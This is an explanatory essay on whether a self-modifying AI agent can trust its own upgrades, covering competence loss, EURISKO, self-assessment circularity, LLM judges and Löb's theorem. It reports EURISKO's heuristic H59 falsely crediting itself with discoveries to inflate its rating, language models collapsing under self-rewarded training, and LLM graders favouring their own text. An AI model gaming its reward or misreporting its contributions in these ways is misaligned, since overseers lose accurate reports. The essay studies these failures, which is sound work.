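# Self-modification and competence: whether an agent can trust its own upgrades

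## What can go wrong when an agent modifies itself?

Self-modification is a change that an agent makes, or brings about, in the code, weights, memory or methods that produce its behaviour. An agent here is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, whether or not it has an inner life. Salib (2026) takes a similar view of goals and beliefs in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, where it is enough that the system acts as if it had them. An upgrade is a self-modification that the agent intends to improve its abilities, whether or not it succeeds. The incumbent is the version in use before the change, and the candidate is the altered version that might replace it.

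Much of the interest in upgrades comes from recursive self-improvement, in which each version helps produce a better next version, including one that is better at making improvements. But an upgrade can leave the agent worse at what it does, and the agent may not notice, because it has to look for the damage with the faculties it has just changed.

### From notes to successors

Self-modifications differ in depth, roughly how much of the agent's later behaviour a change can affect and how hard it is to see what has changed. The shallowest ones alter the notes an agent keeps between tasks (its memory) and the written instructions it starts from (its prompts). Slightly deeper changes, which a programmer can still read, alter the tools it calls and the code around the model, such as the loop that controls when the agent searches, runs a test or stops.

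Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how a neural network turns an input into an output. They are harder to understand than code, which people can read line by line. An agent can change its weights by training, often by fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained network on a smaller and more selective set of examples. It can also edit chosen weights directly, without examples. The deepest change is for the agent to build a new system to replace itself. Whatever runs after an upgrade, whether the altered original or a new system, is the agent's successor.

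Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, instead distinguishes improvements in hardware, learning, code and goals, with around thirty sublevels. Faster hardware alone doesn't change an agent's methods, so it matters less here. New systems built by the agent do belong on the list, because an agent can easily cross the line between changing itself and building something else. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagined an agent whose designers had given it a revulsion against changing its own source code. It could still build proxy agents to run the altered computation, or add a layer of interpreted code on top of itself and rewrite that.

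The depth of a modification is a poor predictor of how dangerous it is. A single line in a memory file permitting the agent to skip its tests could do more harm than a long course of fine-tuning.

### Worse at the same goal

Competence risk is the chance that a self-modification makes an agent worse at pursuing its goals without changing them. Goal drift is a change in the goals themselves. An outside observer can easily confuse the two, so it helps to consider a case where the goals stay fixed and only competence declines.

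Suppose a planner at a delivery depot has one goal, to minimize total driving time. Its search routine compares every possible route, which is slow. The planner's records show that routes with a first leg of more than ten minutes are rarely the fastest, so it rewrites the routine to skip them, and the search now runs ten times faster. Some weeks later a road closes, leaving three routes that take 60, 50 and 40 minutes. The 40-minute route begins with a fifteen-minute drive to the motorway, so the new routine skips it. The planner picks the 50-minute route and correctly logs it as the fastest it considered.

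The planner's goal has not changed. It still ranks routes by driving time and would take the 40-minute one if it were among its options. There is no error message, and the van still arrives. To see the loss, someone would have to run the old and new routines side by side on a day when the difference matters. An observer who saw only the chosen route could not tell whether the planner had lost an option or now had a different goal, such as avoiding the motorway.

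The distinction matters because an agent's reasons differ in the two cases. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any agent has reason to protect its final goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later, but will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns. Methods are like subgoals in this respect. An agent that refused to change how it searches or reasons would forgo most of what it could gain, so a rule against changes, which might work for final goals, would do far more harm if applied to competence.

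### Five kinds of damage

The simplest failure is a bug that makes the changed code crash, run forever or return wrong answers. Bugs often become obvious quickly, which makes them the easiest failures to repair, unless they break the code the agent uses to make repairs.

Instability appears only after repeated changes, each of which looked acceptable when the agent made it. If the planner accepts any faster replacement that does its job at least 99 per cent as well, each step loses little, but fifty steps at the limit of that tolerance reduce performance to 0.99^50, or about 60 per cent, of its original level. Changes can also interact, so two edits that are harmless separately can fail together. Turchin expects this to get worse as the agent grows, because the number of possible internal states rises exponentially with the number of variables, and an agent whose testing does not keep pace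 will accumulate bugs at each stage until it is unreliable.

Degraded reasoning is harder to locate because there may be no single faulty line of code. The system runs as designed, but it weighs evidence badly, gives up on hard problems too early or puts too much confidence in its forecasts. Developers usually compare a new version with the current one on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and an average score can hide this kind of decline. Turchin gives the example of two systems with about the same average. One solves ten out of ten tasks at a difficulty of 100, while the other solves nine out of ten at a difficulty of 110 and fails badly on the tenth. The second may be better for scientific research, but it would be dangerous in a self-driving car.

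A modification can also damage abilities it was not meant to change, and anyone who measures only the ability they set out to improve may miss the loss. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom Turchin quotes, goes further and holds that every gain in one area comes with a loss in another. That is hard to defend as a universal claim, and even where it holds, the gain may be large and the loss too small to matter.

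The last kind is damage to the part of the agent that proposes or tests later changes. Suppose the depot planner checks each new version of itself by comparing its routes with the best ones its own search can find. Once the search discards routes with long first legs, the test no longer includes them either, so the planner gets a perfect score even when one of those routes would have been better.

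Damage to the test an agent uses to judge changes differs from other failures because it affects every later decision about what to change. A planner with a bug can find it if the test is sound. If the test is unsound, the planner may keep the bug, accept new ones and reject good repairs. Suppose a sound test passes one harmful change in twenty and a damaged test passes ten in twenty. Over the next hundred harmful changes, the planner accepts fifty instead of five, and any of the fifty may damage the test further.

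### Omohundro's argument

The best-known explanation of why an agent would run such risks comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008). Self-improvement is one of the drives that Omohundro expects in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless something explicitly counteracts them. Whether an agent's goal is winning at chess or ending poverty, an improvement to its own algorithms helps with every action it takes afterwards, while an ordinary action helps only once. Almost any agent that can foresee the effects of changing itself therefore has a strong reason to look for improvements.

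The same permanence makes mistakes serious. If a change stops the system from functioning, it will never promote its goals again, and if a change garbles the description of its goals, the altered system will work for the wrong thing from then on. Either outcome would be a disaster by the standard of its current goals. Omohundro concludes that systems will "exercise great care in modifying themselves" and will analyze the consequences thoroughly beforehand. In the lecture he added that an agent would want a detailed model of itself before it started.

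Both of his disasters, a dead system and a system with the wrong goals, are extreme cases, and the depot planner suffers neither. But the same reasoning applies to partial losses of competence, as some invented figures show. If the planner has ten million routes still to plan, saving a tenth of a second on each saves about eleven and a half days of computing. If the faster routine misses the best route once in a thousand times, it also sends ten thousand vans on worse routes. A few days of study before the change would be worth the delay, provided that the study can find the fault and that the fault would not soon have been repaired anyway.

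Bostrom accepts the first half of the argument with qualifications. Better reasoning usually helps an agent reach its goals, but an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and an agent might prefer less intelligence if having it uses up time or storage. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself and digests part of its own brain. But he argues that an agent would place a very high value on enhancing itself if it had nearly unbounded goals and could become the first superintelligence, and so shape the future as it prefers.

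The claim that an agent will modify itself carefully also needs a qualification. An agent has a reason to be careful if damaging itself would be a disaster, but that doesn't make it able to be careful. It also has to recognize that a given change is risky and understand itself well enough to locate the risk. Omohundro's claims concern advanced systems, which may well be able to do both, but a system could become able to rewrite itself long before it understands what it is rewriting. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call the arguments for such drives intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", so on the question of care it helps to look at a program that actually rewrote parts of itself.

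### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived EURISKO in 1976 after his earlier program, AM, had stopped making progress. AM explored elementary mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb, about which ideas to pursue. According to Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, AM's ultimate limitation seemed to be that it could not discover new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Lenat intended EURISKO to find them itself. *EURISKO*, his 1983 account of the program, describes how it stored heuristics as the same kind of data structure as the concepts it studied, so that heuristics could examine, alter and combine other heuristics. Each heuristic and concept had a usefulness rating, called Worth, of up to 1,000.

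After about 1,300 hours of computing, EURISKO had designed a fleet for a science-fiction war game. The fleet won a national tournament in 1981, and a new fleet won again in 1982 under changed rules. But about every twelve hours of machine time, Lenat read through the program's output, deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He credited the win 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to EURISKO.

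EURISKO's record on its own code was much worse. Lenat had written its control structure in a form that it could modify, and its attempts to do so "always resulted in bugs", which he blamed on an inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning. One episode closely resembles the depot planner example. LISP, EURISKO's language, has two equality tests. EQUAL compares the contents of two structures, while the faster EQ checks only whether they are the same object in memory. EURISKO worked out that EQ was a special case of EQUAL and went through its own code replacing the slow test with the fast one. Most of these replacements were bugs, though a few were improvements. Lenat concluded that a large program consists of thousands of pieces "in a kind of unstable equilibrium", where a random change is far more likely to produce an error than a useful novelty.

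EURISKO did better when it changed small pieces of code whose form and purpose it had on record, and it sometimes caught its own mistakes. In one run it loosened a heuristic by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The new version came up as potentially relevant much more often, but was truly relevant no more often than the old one. The part of the program that kept score was working in this case, so EURISKO deleted the new version and kept a new rule against making that kind of change.

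Lenat's program EURISKO recorded who or what had created each concept. George Johnson, in an account of the program, writes that the creator listed was Lenat at the start and, as the program ran, increasingly a heuristic. One of the first heuristics that EURISKO synthesised, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, and Lenat and his colleagues could not at first see why. When they monitored it, they found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth, so it was credited with discoveries it had not made.

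This failure happened without any change of goal. EURISKO still favoured heuristics with high ratings, but a high rating was no longer evidence of usefulness. The fault was also hard to repair, because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard that Lenat might add. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. This stopped the cheating, but it also meant that EURISKO could no longer improve that code or correct any fault in it.

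A second incident ended well by luck. During what Lenat calls a daring but ill-advised experiment, EURISKO produced a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and EURISKO happened to eliminate it early. If the program had eliminated heuristics in a different order, it might have deleted much of what it had learned.

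This evidence comes from one man's report on one program, and the report does not include a count of bad changes against good ones. The frequency of EURISKO's bugs is weak evidence about systems that are better at programming. H59 is more troubling because it did not arise from clumsy code. It required only a rating that decided what the program kept and rules that could write to the records behind that rating.

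Lenat read EURISKO's rules each morning. Without a person checking it this way, can an agent judge an upgrade to the faculties it uses to judge, or could a proof or a practical amount of testing show whether the upgrade is sound? What has happened when more recent AI systems rewrote themselves, and can checking keep up as they grow more complex? If some risk always remains, when should an agent refuse an upgrade, as Salib expects AI systems to do, and how much would backups help? Does the risk that an agent will damage itself slow recursive self-improvement, or make the systems that attempt it safer?

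## Can an agent judge an upgrade to the faculties it judges with?

An agent that upgrades its own reasoning has to judge the upgrade twice. Before the change, it has to assess a new version that may reason better than it does, through steps it can't follow. Afterwards, the new version has to judge whether the upgrade worked, and if it didn't, the agent is making that judgement with damaged reasoning. In both cases the agent can do better than guess, mostly by using evidence that the upgrade could not have affected.

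Philosophers have worked on both problems with human beings in mind. People can't rewrite their own reasoning, but they have to decide how far to trust their senses and their future selves.

### Trusting a future self

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle, under which people should treat their future selves as experts. A credence is a degree of belief, running from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If P₀ stands for someone's credences now and P₁ for their credences at some later time, the principle requires that

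P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

for any claim A and any number r. The left side is the credence they give A now, on the supposition that they will later give it r. Someone who knows that by this evening they will be 80 per cent sure that a bridge is closed should be 80 per cent sure already. In ordinary cases this is sensible, because the evening self will have this morning's evidence and some more besides.

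An agent that applied the principle across an upgrade would have to accept in advance whatever it expected its successor to believe. If it expected the successor to be confident in its own reasoning, it would have to share that confidence even if it had not examined the upgrade.

David Christensen gave a counterexample to the reflection principle in 1991. A woman has just taken a drug that makes people believe they can fly. She knows that in an hour she will give "I can fly" a credence of 0.99, so the principle implies that she should give it 0.99 now, before the drug takes effect, which she clearly shouldn't. Van Fraassen (1995), replying to his critics, observed that most of their examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would derange him. An agent facing an upgrade is worse off in one respect, because Ulysses knew how the song would change him.

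Briggs explains in *Distorted Reflection* that the principle's defenders appeal to a diachronic Dutch book, a series of bets over time that a person finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose that before the drug takes effect, the woman sells a bookmaker a ticket that pays a dollar if she can fly. She thinks the chance is 1 per cent, so 2 cents seems a good price. An hour later she buys the ticket back for 98 cents, which by then also seems a good price. She has lost 96 cents whether or not she can fly. She could have avoided the loss by raising her credence to 0.99 at the start, but then she would also have had a reason to step off a roof. Briggs notes that the counterexamples also threaten conditionalization, the standard rule for updating credences on new evidence, because its defenders use the same kind of argument.

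So the principle is safe only if the change between now and later is sound. An agent can't use the principle to find out whether an upgrade is sound, because the agent must already know that to apply it.

### Handing over every decision

Many experts are modest, meaning that they are not certain they deserve deference. The reflection principle becomes inconsistent for such experts, and the usual repair is so weak that it lets someone defer to an expert they regard as an anti-expert. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision with their opinions instead of one's own. The paper proves that this is equivalent to always expecting their estimates to be more accurate than one's own.

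This fits an upgrade well, because an agent that replaces itself with a candidate hands over all its decisions. It also doesn't require the candidate to be perfect. An explanation on the forum LessWrong, *local trust*, describes an adviser, Alice, who is overconfident when she is 75 per cent sure of something. Letting her choose can still be better, whatever the payoffs.

But the word "any" makes the standard hard to meet. Suppose a candidate for the delivery depot predicts whether roads will be open. It always reports 90 per cent confidence but is right 80 per cent of the time, while the incumbent reports 60 per cent confidence and is right 60 per cent of the time. If a wrong prediction loses as much as a right one gains, the depot does better with the candidate. Now suppose that acting on a prediction gains 1 if it is right and loses 6 if it is wrong, and that the planner may also do nothing.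 By the candidate's figures, acting is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.3, so the planner acts. At the candidate's true accuracy, acting is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4. With the incumbent, the planner would do nothing and lose nothing, so on these stakes the depot does worse with the candidate, even though the candidate predicts more accurately.

An incumbent that kept the candidate as an adviser could correct for the candidate's overconfidence by treating "90 per cent" as 80. After a full replacement, that correction is lost unless someone has built it into the successor. An incumbent can therefore have good reason to use a candidate's answers before it has good reason to become the candidate.

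### When a reasoner vouches for itself

A successor that checks its own work faces a problem that Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, describes for sense perception. If someone believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, another person can check by looking or by setting up a camera, but then somebody has to look at the photograph. Even if many such checks showed that 97 per cent of the beliefs were true, each check would still depend on somebody's senses. Epistemic circularity is relying on a faculty to establish that the same faculty is reliable.

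Alston thinks the circularity in a track-record argument for perception does less harm than it appears to. The argument is not logically circular, because "perception is reliable" is not among its premises, which are all about things like goldfinches. Suppose also that a perceptual belief is justified whenever it rests on experience in the normal way and there are no overriding reasons against it. Then people can be justified in believing each premise without first having shown that perception is reliable, and the premises together can justify the conclusion.

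He concedes that the argument can't rationally win over anyone who truly doubts their senses, since a doubter would not accept the premises. He also concedes that no one can reach what he calls full reflective justification, which requires arguing for every premise, and for every premise of those arguments in turn. The chain soon comes back to the reliability it was meant to prove. A reasoner that demands a formal proof of its own soundness faces a stricter version of this difficulty, which comes from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic.

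Alston's defence applies more readily to a birdwatcher than to a newly modified agent, because it holds only if there are no overriding reasons for doubt. The birdwatcher usually has none, but the agent knows that it has just changed how it weighs evidence and that such changes sometimes do damage. If that reason is strong enough, the agent is in the position of Alston's doubter, and checking its work with the altered faculty won't settle the doubt.

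David Lewis's *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971) explains why it is so easy for a method to endorse itself. Lewis considers inductive methods, which are rules for turning evidence into credences. A person can use such a method to estimate how accurate various methods are, including the method itself. Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. A worthless method can be immodest. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who wonders whether crystal-gazing is reliable, looks into her crystal ball and sees the answer "Yes".

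Anyone who trusted a method that fails the test would have to trust its estimate that a rival is better, and so would have to switch. Lewis concludes that immodesty is necessary for stable trust but not sufficient. A successor's approval of itself is therefore weak evidence that it is sound, because a damaged successor can also approve of itself. If the successor estimates that the incumbent was more accurate, the agent has a strong reason to stop and investigate.

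Lewis also tried to use immodesty to pick out a single best method, and the result is a warning to anyone who judges an upgrade by a clean record. He took a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied. Each has a number λ that measures its caution. If things come in k kinds, and s_i of the s things observed so far belong to kind i, the method gives the next thing a probability of

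(s_i + λ/k) / (s + λ)

of belonging to kind i. The effect is the same as adding λ imaginary observations, spread evenly over the kinds, to the real ones. Suppose a new routine has succeeded on all four of its trials, and the two kinds are success and failure. With λ = 2, the probability that it succeeds next time is (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 83 per cent. With λ = 0, it is 100 per cent.

Lewis proved that, when accuracy is measured by squared errors, exactly one of Carnap's methods is immodest for any given sample, meaning that it recommends itself. When everything in the sample is of one kind, as with four successes out of four, that method is λ = 0, which becomes certain that the next case will be of the same kind. Lewis took this as a reason to reconsider the measure of accuracy or the family of methods.

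### Learning that one's judgement is bad

The successor might also discover that something is wrong with it. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish two kinds of bad news about a faculty. It may be unreliable, meaning it doesn't track the truth very well, or anti-reliable, meaning it tends to give wrong answers. They argue that the two call for very different responses, and they prove limits on how mistaken a person can reasonably believe they are about a subject.

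Yes-or-no questions show why there should be such limits. If an agent learns that its answers are right half the time, no better than chance, it should stop relying on them. If it learns that they are wrong 90 per cent of the time, it can reverse each one and be right 90 per cent of the time. An agent that could always correct its beliefs in this way would never settle on the view that its present beliefs are mostly false, because accepting that view would lead it to change them.

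Self-reports are therefore even less informative than Lewis's argument suggests. A coherent successor will tend to report that its current opinions are about right, since it would have dropped any that it thought wrong. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, objects that real people are sometimes more rational for regarding themselves as anti-experts. A successor that kept its trained habits after recognizing them as bad might be in the same position, and could warn others about its errors even if it could not stop making them.

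### What a passed self-test is worth

An agent can calculate how much a self-test should change its confidence in an upgrade. The change depends on how much more likely a good upgrade is to pass than a bad one. Suppose an agent thinks, before any test, that an upgrade has a 70 per cent chance of being good. Good upgrades pass its self-test 95 per cent of the time and bad ones 20 per cent. The probability that the upgrade is good and passes is 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665, and the probability that it is bad and passes is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. After a pass, the probability that it is good is 0.665/0.725, or about 0.92.

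Now suppose that the flaw also tends to make the tester miss it, so that bad upgrades pass 70 per cent of the time. The probability that an upgrade is bad and passes rises to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. After a pass, the probability that the upgrade is good is 0.665/0.875 = 0.76, only slightly higher than the 0.7 the agent started with. The depot planner is in this situation when it checks its routes with a search that no longer considers the ones it is missing.

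Repeating the test adds no evidence if the same blind spot decides every run. A candidate that passes once will then pass every time, so the probability that the upgrade is good is still 0.76 after ten passes. If each run were independent at those same rates, ten passes in a row would raise the probability to about 0.98. An agent that wrongly assumed independence would therefore be 98 per cent sure of an upgrade that has a 24 per cent chance of being bad.

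A second test that does not share the blind spot helps much more. If good upgrades pass it 95 per cent of the time and bad ones 20 per cent, regardless of the self-test result, a single pass raises the probability that the upgrade is good from 0.76 to about 0.94. Failures also remain quite informative when the tester is impaired. Failing the blinded self-test lowers the probability that the upgrade is good from 0.70 to 0.28, so an agent that explained away a failure would be discarding the test's more informative result.

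### Getting outside the circle

One defence of self-assessment is that nobody can avoid it. Alston's argument supports this, and it means that an agent can't escape the problem by refusing every upgrade, because the incumbent also relies on its own judgement when it decides that its present faculties are good enough. But this only shows that circularity alone is no reason to reject a candidate, not that there is a reason to prefer it. If anything, it favours the incumbent, which usually has a longer record in the world.

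That record matters because an agent can often check a faculty without using it. Alston calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to draw on the source itself. Perception may be basic for humans, but a depot planner's upgraded search routine is not, because the planner can compare the route time on the driver's clock with the times for similar routes in the incumbent's old logs. Somebody or something still has to read the clock, so some circularity remains, but much less, since a fault in the search is unlikely to make 50 minutes look like 40.

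A check is independent only to the extent that it would fail for different reasons than the system it checks. Two models trained on the same data may share a blind spot even though they are separate programs. The current agent and its proposed upgrade usually have a lot in common, so comparing them will miss any fault that both inherited. Some results also arrive too late to help. A route planner learns within the hour if a route was slow, but an agent that forecasts events ten years away may go through many upgrades before it learns whether the first one damaged its forecasts.

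An incumbent may also be able to check answers it could not have found. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 89 and 97 do. A slow planner can likewise check a fast one's route by adding up the driving times. The best answer to the worry that a weaker reasoner can't follow a stronger one is that it doesn't have to follow the reasoning to check the result.

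Checking works only for some claims, however. Adding up the times shows that a route takes 50 minutes, but it doesn't show that there is no 40-minute route, and that was the fault in the depot. To rule out a better route, the checker has to search for one or verify a proof that none exists. A judgement about how much weight to give a piece of evidence may include nothing that a weaker reasoner could check. It is also unclear whether checking an answer stays easier than finding one as systems grow more complex.

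### Language models as their own judges

These problems arise in practice with large language models, which can grade text as well as generate it. Developers use them as graders because they are cheap and, on various tasks, agree closely with human annotators. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) tests for self-preference, in which a model rates its own text above text by people or other models that human annotators judge to be equally good.

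All three models tested by Panickssery and colleagues preferred their own text. With simple prompts and no extra training, the models could also tell their own text from other text more than half the time, and fine-tuning made this recognition nearly perfect. When the researchers used prompts and fine-tuning to make the models better or worse at recognizing their own text, the strength of self-preference rose linearly with recognition. Because fine-tuning can change other things too, they also fine-tuned the models on other properties that might have explained the link.

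These models are several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the bias in current systems. But if the relation still holds, a model that is better at recognizing its own writing will be a less neutral judge of it. A candidate upgrade that grades itself may score itself too high, and an incumbent may mark down a better candidate because its answers don't read like the incumbent's own.

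A biased grade does more damage when it becomes the target of training. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat and colleagues trained language models by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, without giving them any correct answers. They rewarded each model for self-consistency, or how well its answers to the same question agreed with one another. At first the models did about as well as models trained on the correct answers. But because the training rewarded consistency rather than correctness, the models risked a collapse in performance as they became more consistent.

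An invented example shows how both things can happen. Suppose a model faces 100 problems, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. On 70 of them it gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time, and on the other 30 it gives the wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, so its accuracy is 54 per cent. If training rewards whichever answer the model gives most often, until it gives that answer every time, it will get all of the 70 right, and its accuracy will rise to 70 per cent without outside help. But it will get all of the other 30 wrong, when it used to get them right 40 per cent of the time. Drawing more answers would not have helped on those, because the same misconception produces most of them.

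Agreement is now perfect, but it would also be perfect if the model answered "1" to every question, and its accuracy could then be close to zero. A model that still gives varied answers to hard problems can raise its reward by settling on a stock answer. It may then start giving that answer to problems it used to solve, so its reward can keep rising while its accuracy falls. In Lenat's program EURISKO, the heuristic H59 distorted the ratings in the same way by crediting itself with the program's discoveries.

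Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping the training early, or using a curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of the problems. A reward that is still rising doesn't show when to stop. A small set of problems with known answers would, but it would bring back the outside check that the method was meant to avoid.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports that self-rewarding methods often collapse, including cases where a model settles on a consistent but wrong answer. It attributes this to a reward that the model being trained produces from a single view of the data. The paper proposes taking supervision from a second view and separating the reward from the model's current version, which made training more stable in its experiments. The separation makes it harder for the model to raise its reward by corrupting its own judge. But the method still uses no correct answers from outside, so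 a mistake that appears in every view of a problem can still earn a reward.

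## Can an agent prove that an upgrade is sound?

An agent can prove some upgrades sound, mainly those that do the same job faster. It can't, in general, prove that a successor will be right whenever the successor acts on a proof in the agent's own formal system. It also can't prove that a successor reasons well until someone has defined exactly what reasoning well means.

A proof, where possible, can cover cases that nobody thought to test. The depot planner's faster search went wrong only after a road closed. If the planner had first tried to prove that the new search always finds a route as short as the old one's, the proof would have failed for any map where the best route has a long first leg.

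### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with two parts running side by side. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning or planning program. The other searches for proofs about the whole machine, including itself.

The proofs start from axioms that a programmer writes into the machine. These describe how each hardware instruction changes the memory, what the programmer knows about the environment, and what counts as reward or cost. They also include the rules of arithmetic and probability and the machine's own initial code. Including the code isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text. A utility function defines what the machine should maximize, such as its expected total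 reward over the rest of its lifetime.

The searcher runs short programs that generate proofs, and it gives longer programs a smaller share of the computing time. A program can add a line to a proof only by quoting an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines or recording what is in the machine's memory, so no invalid step can get in. It also writes a piece of code that might carry out a rewrite. The search succeeds when a proof ends in a line of the form

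u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t)

where u is expected utility. The machine then checks that it still has time to act before t, waits for that moment and hands control to the new code, which may replace all the old software, including the proof searcher.

"Do not switch" means continuing the search, so the comparison includes any better rewrite the machine might find later. Suppose the depot planner has found a rewrite that would save 100 hours of driving. Its axioms imply that another day's search would find an incompatible rewrite that saves 150 hours, and that the delay would reduce this saving by 5 hours. Waiting would therefore save 145 hours, so the planner can't prove that it should switch now.

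Schmidhuber calls a rewrite that passes this test "globally optimal", meaning that making the rewrite now is worth more than waiting for the searcher to produce another. This optimality holds only relative to one utility function, one set of axioms and one initial searcher, and it assumes that the axioms are consistent. A much better rewrite may exist that this searcher would never find or could never prove useful.

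Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, partly because the search for a proof takes so long. If a proof-generating program needs f steps and gets a share P of the computing time, the search takes roughly f/P steps to complete it. With ten possible instructions, a program of twenty instructions gets a share of 10^-20. If it needs a thousand steps, the search takes about 10^23, or some 3,000 years on a computer that performs a trillion steps a second. Schmidhuber proves that his search is as fast as possible up to a constant factor, but that factor includes 1/P. He hoped the machine would find a faster searcher early on, and left open which theorems a programmer should supply to get it started.

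The other reason is that many useful changes have no available proof. A planner whose axioms contain little about traffic can't prove that a new way of forecasting traffic will save time, though it may easily prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the installation time. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, and replies that without a proof "humans cannot do much either". This underrates what people do without proof, since developers routinely adopt software based on good test results.

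### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Even with a fast search and good axioms, an agent is limited in what it can prove about a successor that also relies on proofs. This limit comes from two theorems about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine can check.

Let S be a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. Arithmetic can encode proofs as numbers, so S can express statements about its own proofs. Write S ⊢ A for "S proves A", □A for the arithmetical statement that a proof of A in S exists, and ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) is that S cannot prove its own consistency:

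S ⊬ ¬□⊥

Löb's theorem (1955) is more general:

if S ⊢ □A → A, then S ⊢ A

Someone who trusts S will accept "if S proves A, then A is true" for every statement A. Together, these conditionals mean that S is sound. By Löb's theorem, S can prove one of them only if it can prove the corresponding A. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where A is ⊥, because "□⊥ → ⊥" is equivalent to "¬□⊥".

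Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out the proof line by line. It uses a sentence L that refers to itself and amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then A". In symbols, L ↔ (□L → A). Suppose that S ⊢ □A → A. The argument then has four steps:

1. If L has a proof, so does □L → A, which is equivalent to L. The statement □L also has a proof, because S can verify any proof that exists. Combining the two gives a proof of A. S can carry out this reasoning itself, so S ⊢ □L → □A.
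2. With the supposition that S ⊢ □A → A, it follows that S ⊢ □L → A.
3. But □L → A is equivalent to L, so S ⊢ L.
4. Since S proves L, it also proves □L, and step 2 then gives S ⊢ A.

If S could prove "if S proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could therefore prove that 0 = 1. A system that could prove itself sound could prove anything.

### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for self-modifying agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent design tiles if each version would approve a successor of the same design, so the design repeats like tiles across a floor.

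Suppose an incumbent takes an action a only after proving in S that a is good by its own standard, written G(a). A candidate follows the same rule in the same system but finds proofs faster. By reading the candidate's code, the incumbent can prove, for any action a,

candidate does a → □G(a)

Before handing over control, it wants to prove

candidate does a → G(a)

To conclude that an action is good because its successor can prove it good, the agent needs to prove □G(a) → G(a), meaning that if a is provably good, then a is good. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions it can already prove good. The Löbian obstacle is that the agent will act on its own proof that an action is good but can't approve a copy of itself that would do the same.

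The incumbent could try to check the candidate's possible actions one at a time, but an agent that could do this would have little use for the candidate. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with the Vingean principle, that an account of trust must allow for a successor whose particular choices nobody can predict. The incumbent must then base its trust on general properties of how the successor decides. One such property is that the successor acts only on proofs in S, but the obstacle prevents the incumbent from relying on it.

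Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to look for proofs. When the assistant finds one, the machine has to check every line, even though it can predict the result. This is merely tedious with an assistant, but a machine that has been replaced by its upgrade is no longer there to check the upgrade's proofs.

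The obstacle is stricter than the circularity that Alston found in arguments for trusting perception. Those arguments rely on perception to conclude that perception is reliable, but a consistent formal system can't prove its own soundness even by a circular argument.

### Approving only weaker successors

A stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. Let S₀ be the original system, and let each Sₙ₊₁ be Sₙ plus the axioms that whatever Sₙ proves is true. An agent that reasons in S₅ can approve a successor that reasons in S₄, which can approve one in S₃. After five upgrades the agent reasons in S₀ and can't approve any further successor in this way.

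Starting with a stronger system only postpones the end of the sequence. An agent might begin with a system that contains every Sₙ and can therefore prove each of them sound. But its first successor has to use some particular Sₙ, which leaves only finitely many further upgrades. Mathematicians have extended the sequence much further using infinite numbers called ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals also ends.

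An agent that followed this rule would also lose the ability to prove some theorems with each upgrade, which is the kind of damage it wanted proofs to prevent. For example, S₁ can prove that S₀ is consistent, but S₀ can't.

### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that avoid the descent. One is an endless series of systems T₀, T₁, T₂, ..., in which each Tₙ trusts the next provided that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. If set theory is consistent, each system can confirm by calculation that its own number meets this condition, so each agent can approve the next without end. No system in the series can prove that every number meets the condition, and this keeps the series from becoming inconsistent. The drawback is that T₀ proves that some number fails the condition, and therefore that set theory contains a contradiction.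 Mathematicians have no reason to believe this, and an agent that is supposed to act only on proofs should not have a proof of it.

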